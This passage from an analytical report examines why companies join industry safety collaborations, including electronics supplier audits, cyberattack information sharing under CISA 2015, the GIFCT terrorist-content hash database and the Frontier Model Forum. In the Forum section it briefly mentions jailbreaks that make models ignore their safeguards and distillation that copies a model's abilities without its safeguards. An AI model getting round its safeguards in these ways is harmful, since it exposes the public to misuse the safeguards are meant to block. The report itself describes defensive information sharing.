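Fang and Cho recommend monitoring firms' audit effort in markets where competition is fierce and consumers switch brands easily. The RBA partly does this by requiring members to audit half of their high-risk major suppliers, but this rule governs the number of audits more than their thoroughness.

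### Savings, customers or critics

These models explain when cooperation would benefit firms, but there is little evidence of why particular electronics firms joined. Nobody seems to have compared members with similar companies that stayed out, as researchers did for chemicals and clothing. The group had seven member companies in 2004 and almost 100 in 2014, according to BSR, a business advisory organization that helped set it up. A series of worker suicides in 2010 at Foxconn, which assembles products for Apple and other brands, drew worldwide criticism, but the two totals don't show whether companies joined faster afterwards.

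Apple's response suggests that saving money on audits was not its main concern. In January 2012 it hired an outside organization to inspect its foreign suppliers, according to Mark Anner of Pennsylvania State University. Anner writes that corporations use audit results to establish legitimacy with consumers and potential protesters. But Apple may also have calculated that another scandal would cost it more than the inspections.

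BSR also reports that, ten years after the founding, companies "continue to seek evidence" that participation would bring measurable business benefits. If audit savings had been the main reason for joining, members should have been able to measure them by counting the audits they no longer paid for. In the Responsible Business Alliance's *2023 Annual Report*, more than 90 percent of members surveyed said membership helped them demonstrate their commitment to responsible conduct. This fits legitimacy pressure, but it is weak evidence because the RBA surveyed its own members and requires all members except Supporters to announce their membership publicly.

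Customers' demands explain the spread of the code better than they explain the growth in membership. Members' direct suppliers, which the Responsible Business Alliance has estimated number in the thousands, must follow the code. But the Alliance's rules don't require these suppliers to join, and they can pass an audit without joining. A customer may still ask a supplier to join, or a supplier may join to please a customer. Members at the higher levels also get a vote on the code, and dues cover membership of the Responsible Minerals Initiative, a related program on raw materials.

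Public criticism probably best explains why brands began auditing, and savings probably best explain why they then chose to audit together. Neither fully explains why other companies joined later. In other industries, too, similar companies have made different choices. Ha and colleagues note that Coca-Cola and PepsiCo share audits through a group called AIM-PROGRESS, but Dr Pepper does not. They also note that the liquor company Bacardi left the group in 2018, while its competitor Diageo stayed.

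### Whether factories improved

BSR reports that all the group's members were applying the code at their suppliers' factories by the end of 2012, but this doesn't show how workers fared. In 2008, four years after the code began, CAFOD found that electronics workers in Mexico still regularly suffered abuses. Without a comparison group, this finding can't show whether conditions would have been worse without the code.

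The best evidence on audits comes from studies that didn't compare shared audits with separate ones. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, when they had less training, or when they had visited the same supplier before. The RBA uses approved audit firms and separate reviewers, which may reduce these problems, but it allows the factory to pay for the audit.

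*Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) includes a study, written with Short and Toffel, of a global clothing brand whose own employees recorded more violations than outside auditors did. Outside auditors performed better in places where the brand also used its own staff. Replacing its own visits with a shared report may therefore save a company money but leave it knowing less about its suppliers.

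In another of Palmarozzo's studies, suppliers were more likely to correct violations when the buyer that audited them took a larger share of their output. This result favors cooperation, because ten customers that each buy a tenth of a factory's output might together have as much influence as a single dominant customer, provided they all insist on the same corrections. RBA members must insist on correction of the most serious violations, but it may be that no customer cares enough to press a factory about lesser ones.

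Under the RBA's rules, a factory can also avoid an audit by answering a questionnaire about its own practices. If its answers lower its risk rating far enough, members no longer need to audit it to meet their quota. Anyone could read the Accord's inspection reports, but an RBA report belongs to the factory, so outsiders can't easily check whether the factories that avoided audits were safer.

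## Technology firms sharing data on cyberattacks and terrorist content

American banks report cyberattacks to an industry body that passes the reports on to their competitors. A bank that explains how hackers got into its network has to describe its own failure, sometimes before its customers have heard of it. Electronics brands, by contrast, share inspections of factories that mostly belong to other companies. Online platforms also have an exchange, for terrorist videos and images, but the shared material shows what a company caught rather than what it missed. The American government encouraged industries to share data on cyberattacks with little threat behind the request, whereas European governments were threatening to punish online platforms when four platforms founded their exchange.

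### How an attack report travels

In the United States, companies share information about cyberattacks mainly through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each of which serves one sector, such as banking or electricity. President Clinton called for them in 1998, and financial firms set up one of the first the next year. There are now at least 28, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*.

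Suppose criminals email malicious software to a bank's employees. The bank's security staff pick out "indicators", details that would help another company recognize the attack, such as the sender's address, the server the software contacts and a digital fingerprint of the file. They send these to the banking center. Analysts there check them, leave out the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, mark how widely recipients may share them, and send them to the other members. Another bank can then load them into its security software, which blocks email from that address and any connection to that server.

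The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also runs an exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which companies, ISACs, and state and foreign governments can use for free. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, describes how it works. Software checks each submission for personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. AIS then removes the source's name and forwards the indicators automatically in real time. CISA adds its own score to each indicator so that recipients can ignore the ones likely to cause false alarms.

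Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) usually charge dues that rise with a member's size, and a member also needs staff who can write reports and use the ones it receives. The larger risks come from the reports, which may reach a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer, as a written safety evaluation may. A competitor could also use a report to spend less on its own security, because the reporting member has already done the work.

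### Two models of sharing

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled this last problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). A simplified version with imaginary figures shows how it arises. Two firms each expect to lose 100/(1 + *s*) to hackers, where *s* is the firm's own security spending plus, if the other firm shares its information, half of what the other firm spends.

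| | Total cost to firm A | Total cost to firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm shares | 19 | 19 |
| Both firms share | 16 | 16 |
| Only firm B shares | 14.5 | 19 |

A firm that receives no information does best by spending 9, which cuts its expected loss from 100 to 10, for a total cost of 19. If both firms share, each can spend 6 and receive the equivalent of 3 from its competitor, which gives it the same protection for a total cost of 16. If firm A uses firm B's information but sends nothing back, B must again spend 9. A then receives the equivalent of 4.5 and spends 4.5, for a total cost of 14.5.

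Each firm would therefore like to receive reports without sending any, but if both try this, their costs return to 19. Even when both share, they spend too little. If each spent 7.5 instead of 6, both would pay slightly less in total, about 15.7. But a firm that raises its spending alone pays the full cost of the increase, while its competitor gets part of the benefit.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn reach these conclusions more generally. Sharing lets firms obtain a given level of security for less money, so they spend less. Security may improve or get worse as a result, though in the example it stays the same. Without a reward for sharing or a penalty for withholding, each firm will try to free ride. Legal risk further discourages sharing. If sending reports cost each firm 3 in lawyers' fees and expected lawsuits, the whole saving from sharing would disappear.

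Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more optimistic result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), a model in which customers care about security. Two firms decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that customers trust is under less pressure to cut its price. Sharing and security spending reinforce each other. Large firms benefit more from sharing, as do firms in industries whose products are close substitutes, because price competition is strongest there. By contrast, James Ellis of INPO said that weak competition helped nuclear utilities to be open.

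The Cyber Threat Alliance has features of both models. Most of its members are security companies that sell competing products, which fits Gal-Or and Ghose's view that competitors can gain from sharing. It also requires members to contribute intelligence, which suggests that some are tempted to free ride.

### Who contributes

AIS is not an industry body, but the inspector general has published figures on its use that show how unevenly participants contribute.

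| Year | Non-federal participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators depended on a few large contributors. One federal agency had been supplying about 9 million, and the total fell sharply when it stopped in 2022. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the agency had security concerns about transferring data to AIS. The total recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Everyone else contributed about 545,000 to that collection, slightly more than the 514,000 from all participants the year before.

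This looks like Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small, but the large contributor may not have given up much. It passes on data that its customers' systems generate, so sharing another indicator takes very little extra effort, and a company that sells security has commercial reasons to be known for sharing. Many of the others may have had nothing useful to send. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, told Bloomberg Government that small hospitals and companies benefit most from sharing because they can't afford every security product. A small hospital that only receives reports is free riding in Olson's sense, but it could not contribute much.

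The number of non-federal participants in AIS fell by about two thirds between 2020 and 2024, although the service was free and the law protected those who shared. DHS OIG blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. CISA officials also said that users had trouble finding indicators relevant to their industry and that some preferred industry-specific data. ISACs provide that kind of data and can pass AIS indicators on to their members, so some of the companies that left may have lost very little.

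The inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS. Only ten replied, all of them private organizations, and they found it useful. Participants that had lost interest in AIS probably didn't reply.

### When legal protection lapsed

The protection came from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). According to two law firms, WilmerHale in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) and Wiley Rein in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the Act lets companies monitor their networks for threats and share indicators with one another or with the government, even if another law would forbid it. Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims. They also keep attorney-client privilege over what they share, and the government must treat their commercial information as confidential.

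The Act seems to have made it much easier to set up an exchange. In conference remarks published by Inside Cybersecurity, Ari Schwartz, who leads an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, said companies used to spend months or even years negotiating antitrust and privacy terms before they could share data. After 2015, he said, most of these agreements took days.

Congress had given the Act a ten-year term and did not renew it in time. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress then extended the Act to the end of September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a temporary spending bill has since extended it to December 11, 2026.

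Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, refuses to support a long renewal unless it comes with limits on how federal officials may pressure social media companies about speech, so the delay had little to do with cybersecurity. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked for a ten-year extension.

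This dispute is useful for studying why firms share data, because researchers rarely find a safety collaboration in which the cost of taking part suddenly rises for reasons unrelated to the members. Here the legal risk rose overnight, while the threat from hackers and the value of other companies' reports stayed the same. If firms were weighing costs against benefits and the two were close, sharing should have dropped.

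Most observers noticed little change in sharing. About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that sharing between industry and government was holding steady, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* later described the lapse's effect on sharing as limited. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), published a year after the law first expired, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said he hadn't seen "too much change".

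Schwartz, however, said a week into the first lapse that companies were already sharing less because lawyers were returning to the process, though he expected no harm that month. He was campaigning for renewal and gave no figures. Andersen and Daniel also wanted the Act renewed, but their reports of little change are somewhat more persuasive because saying that sharing had collapsed would have helped their case.

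The law firm Goodwin (2025) advised caution, suggesting that clients consider sharing only factual information that was not legally privileged and would not embarrass them if it came out. It also recommended that they join an ISAC to get information about their industry. A company that followed both suggestions would receive more information than before and share less, much like firm A in the example.

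The lapses were a weak test of how firms respond to legal risk. The first lasted six weeks and the second only a few days. Companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protection, and in October 2025 senators introduced a bill to make it retroactive. The February 2026 extension applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, so companies that had kept sharing were protected. Some companies also had other protection because certain ISACs offer their members their own safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government. Federal staff cuts also reduced the number of alerts CISA sent over the same year, so even a clear drop in sharing would have been hard to attribute to the lapses.

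The lapses may have had more effect on organizations that weren't yet sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting, or existing ones from expanding. Schwartz had similarly predicted in Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week* that new agreements would slow down most. This fits cost-benefit calculation, because only newcomers still have to pay to negotiate agreements, and their lawyers now cost more.

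Habit among security staff may also have kept companies sharing reports. Andersen described the cooperation as based on relationships and operational need. An analyst who has exchanged warnings with counterparts at other banks for ten years probably sees it as part of the job, and might continue until a company lawyer objected. That would be normative pressure, but reports would flow just as steadily if companies had calculated that the benefits still exceeded the risks. Weekly counts of what each ISAC member sent before, during and after the lapses would be much better evidence than these impressions. They could show whether reports fell most at companies with cautious lawyers or at those that received the least in return.

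A different kind of cost increase did drive members away from the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments and provided services without charge until its federal funding ended. *Senate Bill Seeks to Restore Funding for Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Edwards, 2026) describes a proposal that would restore the funding and direct CISA to win back the members lost since then. Governments are not firms, and town budgets are tight, but a yearly bill that somebody has to approve is still harder to ignore than a small increase in the chance of a lawsuit.

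### Shared fingerprints of terrorist content

Government pressure helped lead social media companies to create their own exchange. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017. About two weeks earlier, the British prime minister and the French president had said they would look into making platforms legally liable for terrorist content they failed to remove. Days after the founding, Germany's parliament passed a law with fines of up to 50 million euros for platforms that repeatedly left illegal content online. Israel Hayom (2024) also attributes the forum to pressure from American and European governments. The threats of summer 2017 can't be the only reason the four companies cooperated, because they had announced plans for a shared database in December 2016. European officials had already been pressing them for some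 time by then.

The database contains digital fingerprints, or hashes, rather than videos and images. When a member finds a terrorist video, its software calculates a hash, a string of numbers that depends on the content but can't be turned back into the video. The member adds the hash to the database. Other members' software can then calculate hashes for files that people upload to their services and look for matches. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove a matching file, which matters because a news report may contain the same footage as a propaganda video.

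An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel, so uploaders could easily avoid detection. Platforms also use methods that give similar-looking files similar hashes. Facebook's PDQ, for example, reduces an image to a 256-bit hash. The hashes of two unrelated images will differ in about 128 bits, while those of an image and a slightly cropped or compressed copy may differ in only a few. A platform can treat any image within, say, 30 bits of a known one as a probable match. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

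GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) says the database contains about 2.4 million hashes, including roughly 123,500 that members added in 2025. Members also use a forum system to communicate during attacks that have an online element, such as a shooting that the gunman livestreams. The forum activated it 14 times in 2025, in response to events in seven countries.

A hash is much safer to share than a report of a cyberattack because it doesn't reveal that the company's defenses failed, and a rival can't use it to win customers. Large platforms may also gain when smaller competitors use their hashes. In GIFCT (2026), members of the forum's board say that extremists increasingly move between services. A video that survives on a small site can therefore keep returning to a large one through links and new uploads. The small site gets millions of hashes that it could never have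 collected itself.

### Who joined and who left

An applicant to the forum must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, and regularly publish figures on what it removes. It must also publicly commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, support civil society groups that oppose extremism, and be interested in technical tools. Forum staff help applicants meet these requirements, and existing members and the board help confirm each new member. A company's absence therefore doesn't always mean it chose to stay out.

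These requirements changed what some companies published. In 2025, three of the platforms working with the forum's advisers issued their first transparency reports, and six publicly committed to human rights. But the rules don't limit how much terrorist content may remain on a service, and an applicant can meet the technical requirement by expressing interest in the database. A platform could therefore join, publish its reports and never check an upload against the hashes. The total number of hashes doesn't show how many members use them.

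The forum grew from four members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025 and 44 by November 2026. TikTok, Snap, Roblox, SoundCloud, GitHub, 4D Hype and the AI developer Anthropic all joined in 2025. By September 2026, GIFCT's *Membership* page also listed Bluesky, Linktree and Spotify. Some members have the same owner (Microsoft, for example, owns both GitHub and LinkedIn), so the totals overstate the number of independent decisions to join.

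Most of this growth came too late for pre-emption to explain it. The European Union adopted a regulation in 2021 requiring platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, so a company that joined in 2025 could not have been trying to prevent that regulation. The regulation may instead have made the forum's tools more valuable, because a platform that automatically blocks known videos will receive fewer orders to remove them.

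The forum's membership page advertises both practical help, in the form of a database, research and support during attacks that only members receive, and greater credibility with policymakers, users and civil society. SoundCloud, which carries music and podcasts, may have wanted either. It probably has less terrorist content to deal with than YouTube, which makes the tools less useful to it, but it was also a less obvious target for politicians.

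In 2025, X, formerly Twitter, became the first founding member to leave the forum. The forum said X wanted to concentrate on its internal safety work, but relations were already strained. In August 2024, BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility* relayed a Sunday Times report that other members believed X's seat on the board was undermining the forum. They were concerned about posts by Hamas on X, which had reduced its content moderation after Elon Musk bought it. The situation resembles the chemical industry's reputation commons, except that the members feared for the reputation of the collaboration itself.

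X's departure is hard to explain by a change in the forum's tools, which were still available and as useful as before for finding terrorist videos. X's new owner cared less about the approval of governments and campaigners, which suggests that Twitter had belonged partly to win that approval. But X had also dismissed many of the employees who would have used the tools, so membership may also have become less useful to it. Complaints from other members may have made leaving more attractive, but the public record doesn't show whether those members pushed X to leave.

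### What threats can and can't explain

The platforms' experience suggests that an outside threat can quickly produce a collaboration if it is aimed at a few large companies. Any of the four founders would have been conspicuous if it had stayed out, as a nuclear utility would have been in 1980. But collaborations can also form without a threat. At least 28 American industries have an ISAC, and the government mostly got them by asking.

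How much companies use an exchange seems to depend more on what they get back. AIS had government backing and legal protection throughout its decline, but it sent many participants data they found hard to use. The database of hashes gives a small platform data it can use immediately. The same reasoning would also explain why established members of cyberattack exchanges carried on when their legal protection lapsed, if the warnings they received were worth the added risk.

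Two facts fit this less well. First, the ten organizations that answered the inspector general said AIS was useful, and inadequate recruiting may have hurt it more than poor data did. If so, participation depended partly on whether anyone at CISA kept in touch, which has little to do with a calculation of benefits. Second, members of the forum added more than 120,000 hashes in 2025, though a member gets nothing back directly for adding one. It has already found the video and can block further copies on its own service without telling anyone. Once a company's software has calculated a hash, sharing it takes almost no effort, so even a weak sense of obligation to the other members might be enough. Describing a break-in to competitors is much riskier, and a sense of obligation would probably not have been enough without the 2015 Act or some other protection.

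## AI developers and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which six American AI developers publish safety guidance, fund research and warn one another about weaknesses in their models. A developer that reports such a weakness takes much the same risk as a bank that reports a break-in, because the other members are its closest competitors. Members did not agree to share this kind of information until 20 months after the Forum was founded. Joining had committed them to much less, so a company may have had different reasons for joining and for agreeing to share.

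### Five days after the White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments about AI safety. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models can do. They also promised to establish or join a forum or other mechanism for sharing information. On July 26, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced the Frontier Model Forum.

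The founders probably planned the Forum while negotiating the commitments, because five days is too short to set up an organization. Announcing it so soon showed the White House that they were keeping a promise. But Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise and did not help found the Forum. The promise was also easy to keep. Wang and colleagues credited all 16 companies that eventually signed with belonging to a forum, because they had all joined a consortium organized by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Pressure from the White House can explain why a company joined a forum, but not why four competitors set up their own organization.

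The founders' stated reasons were about safety. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reports that they wanted to promote safety research and standards and develop best practices, and called on other companies to join. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave Congress a similar account in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), writing that the Forum did its work in anticipation of the abilities AI has now. Sincere concern about safety may well have played a part, especially among people who run safety teams, but founders who wanted approval or milder laws would have given the same reasons.

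The companies plausibly wanted milder laws. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act in the summer of 2023, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. The White House commitments were to apply only until regulations on the same issues took effect, so the companies, unlike the electric utilities in Climate Challenge, did not openly offer them as a substitute for law. They may still have hoped that a working industry body would influence the regulations, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

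Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on May 20, 2024, according to its *Publications* page, where the announcement's headline gives their purpose as "to promote AI safety". The next day, an international AI summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies, including all six Forum members, signed new commitments. Amazon and Meta may have wanted to arrive as members, and they may also have wanted help with the commitments, which required each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The Forum's extensive guidance on such frameworks is public, so the only advantage members have here is a say in what it recommends.

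Pressure from Washington then eased when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two months later, all six members still signed the agreement to share information, and in June 2026 Meserole listed the same six as members. This suggests that companies did not belong only to satisfy the Biden administration. However, the Forum had spent the previous year preparing the agreement, and European rules for the most capable models were due to take effect in August 2025.

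Staying until 2026 is also weak evidence of commitment, because members may not have been free to leave. In 2024, the Forum asked members on its membership page to promise at least three years of funding. That would commit Amazon and Meta until May 2027. If the same rule applied to the founders, their three years ended in July 2026, a month after Meserole's testimony.

### What members promise and pay

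An applicant to the Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it supports outside evaluations and that its own safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release. Once admitted, it must take part in workshops and help pay for the Forum's work.

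The Forum's funding is trivial for companies of this size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the six members split the 2025 figure equally, each would pay $500,000. The nuclear utilities gave INPO $11 million for its first full year, when a dollar bought far more.

The founders also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund with several philanthropic backers. One of its grants paid for a 322-question test that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The test is a collective benefit because regulators, academics and safety teams at any company can use it.

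The Forum's four founding companies had little incentive to free ride. Each held a large share of the industry's reputation, and its absence would have been obvious. Even a small gain from approval, influence on regulation or fewer accidents would have justified spending $500,000, so joining is poor evidence of how much a company cared about any of these.

The safety requirements could cost a company much more, but only if it did not already meet them. The founders wrote the criteria and had already promised the White House that they would do much of what the criteria require. A developer without a safety team would have to build one before applying.

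Most of the Forum's board members hold policy or public affairs posts. Anthropic sends its head of global affairs, and OpenAI its head of national security policy. This suggests that the companies see the Forum partly as a way of dealing with governments, but the evidence is not strong, because companies usually send such people to industry bodies and technical staff do much of the work. The Forum's *Our mission* page states that the organization does not lobby, though it answers government requests for comment on proposed guidance.

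### Eligible companies that stayed out

The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer slightly less than a year behind the leaders can therefore qualify. Even so, most of the White House signatories outside the Forum were never realistic candidates. Palantir and Salesforce, for instance, mainly sell software that uses other companies' models.

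Inflection may have been eligible in 2023, when it signed the White House commitments alongside the Forum's founders. But Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. Nvidia develops models but makes most of its money selling chips to Forum members, so it may see less need to join them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest example of an eligible firm that has not joined. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so it does not object to every public promise about safety. It may have doubted that its safety record would meet the Forum's requirement, or it may not have wanted to share information with OpenAI, which Musk sued in 2024. Musk's social media company X also left the forum on terrorist content in 2025, which fits a general reluctance to work through industry bodies. These explanations are inferred from xAI's situation,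 not given by the company.

Some Chinese developers are probably also close enough to the frontier to qualify for membership. But the Forum's members treat several of them as a security threat, and sharing with them might break American export controls. Counting these developers as free riders would be a mistake, because the members would have been very unlikely to let them in.

### What members share and what stays confidential

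The March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards). They can also report threats, such as the methods of a group trying to break into a developer's systems, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

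A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can save competitors from discovering the problem through an incident. But it also shows them that the reporting company's safeguards failed. Reporting a dangerous capability may reveal how advanced an unreleased model is. The agreement is meant to reduce these drawbacks by limiting what recipients may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing a model or fixing a company's own security gaps, and all of them must serve safety or security. A member may not use a report simply to make its product more attractive.

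Before the agreement, the Forum had shared information in a less risky way. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. The information was going to be public anyway, so the publishing company gave up little by letting its competitors know.

The information members exchange is confidential. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gave no numbers and did not identify the contributors. The forum on terrorist content publishes how many hashes its members add each year. The AI developers may have better reasons for secrecy, since a published jailbreak is useful to attackers, but publishing totals would reveal very little.

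Without totals, outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some only read what the others send. The agreement is voluntary, and Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model of cybersecurity predicts free riding under voluntary sharing unless members face a penalty for withholding information. The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That may be true, but the Forum does not describe any of them.

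The Forum plans to extend the exchange to other frontier developers, starting with a pilot. This would make warnings more useful, because an attacker who fails with one model can move to another. It would also give non-members some of the benefits of membership, which should make joining less attractive if firms decide by weighing costs and benefits. Members that mainly wanted to keep an advantage over outsiders would have reason to oppose the plan. The members' willingness to try it suggests that they see some collective benefit in safer competitors or expect useful reports in return.

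Legal risk is still a reason not to share information. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given the government. Members had already hired lawyers to answer such questions for the 2025 agreement, so a company that joins later should spend less to start sharing.

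### Warnings about copied models

Members have since used the Forum for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The report is credible partly because the Forum had published a brief on the subject six weeks earlier.

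The copying works through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from another company's model. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic on three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic judged that they had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. That is an average of about 670 per account, which may not look suspicious for a business customer. A company is more likely to notice the pattern if a competitor has told it what to look for.

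The Forum's stated concern is security. Meserole argues that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so hostile governments and criminals can use the copy for attacks. That is a real danger if the copied model is good at hacking and anybody can download it. But Toner says the copying was meant to train models that would compete directly with the American companies' products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore stand to gain customers by stopping the copying, whether or not doing so improves safety.

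Sharing warnings also gives developers a reason to be members. If OpenAI and Google block a group of accounts, the people behind them will probably turn to a developer that hasn't heard about them. The warnings are a member-only benefit, which the cost-benefit explanation requires, and they are probably worth far more than the dues. This benefit may explain why companies stay, but it can't explain why they joined in 2023 and 2024, before they reported copying on this scale.

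Members also benefit unevenly from protection against copying. Bloomberg named only three of the six members. Meta has less to lose from copying because it has released many of its models for anyone to download. If Meta contributes as much to these warnings as OpenAI does, something other than protection from copying must be motivating it.

### How signatories scored on their promises

If Forum membership is substantive, members should do more about safety than other developers. The best available comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who examined how well all 16 signatories had kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for each indicator it had demonstrably met.

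Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest, with 13. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Those scores may reflect secrecy more than poor security, because a company has good reason not to publish how it guards a model. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but many did so only because they did not make models that produce either.

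| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Signatories outside the Forum | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The six members of the Forum had the six highest scores. A small part of the gap between members and other companies is circular, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and seven companies received it, largely for being in the Forum. Leaving out that indicator shrinks the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 32, assuming all six members got the point.

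A more serious problem is that the Forum selects its members partly for the qualities that the scores measure. Applicants need published guidelines, safety reviews and support for outside evaluations, each of which would also help them score well on the commitments. Most members are also large companies whose many researchers and policy staff produce the kind of documents that Wang and colleagues looked for.

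The companies also have different businesses. A promise to test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons makes sense for OpenAI but much less for Salesforce. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments seem inappropriate for some signatories.

The early signers and the Forum's members were almost the same companies, so early signing does not provide separate evidence. Of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, only Inflection never joined the Forum, and it scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the September group. The high average for early signers therefore comes entirely from Forum members. But Inflection had lost most of its staff, so its low score does not show that membership made the difference either.

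Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first companies to sign already worked in ways that suited the commitments than that they benefited from signing two months earlier. That would resemble Climate Challenge, where the utilities most inclined to join early were probably already cleaner.

Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only seven months when the scoring period ended, and each scored 66.7 percent. The four founders averaged 78.3 percent after 17 months. The gap in this small comparison could exist because membership gradually improves a company's practices or because the most safety-minded companies founded the Forum. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to score Amazon's and Meta's practices from before they joined in May 2024 and see whether the two companies then improved faster than similar companies outside the Forum.

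Even then, the scores would measure only what companies publish. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its services prevents some abuse from being detected. The first version of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, so the first seven companies could sign without promising anything about their existing products.

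### Promises that carry a penalty

The White House commitments had no mechanism to check whether companies kept them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when such promises would work. In the model, two developers race for a large prize, such as control of a new market. A developer that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves at normal speed. One that skips them moves faster but risks causing a disaster and losing everything.

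Suppose the prize is worth 100, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and a developer that wins this way has a 60 percent chance of a disaster. The model measures gains per unit of time, so winning faster makes the prize worth more. If the cost of precautions is negligible compared with the prize, a developer can expect the following:

| | Competitor takes precautions | Competitor skips precautions |
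|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips precautions | 60 | 30 |

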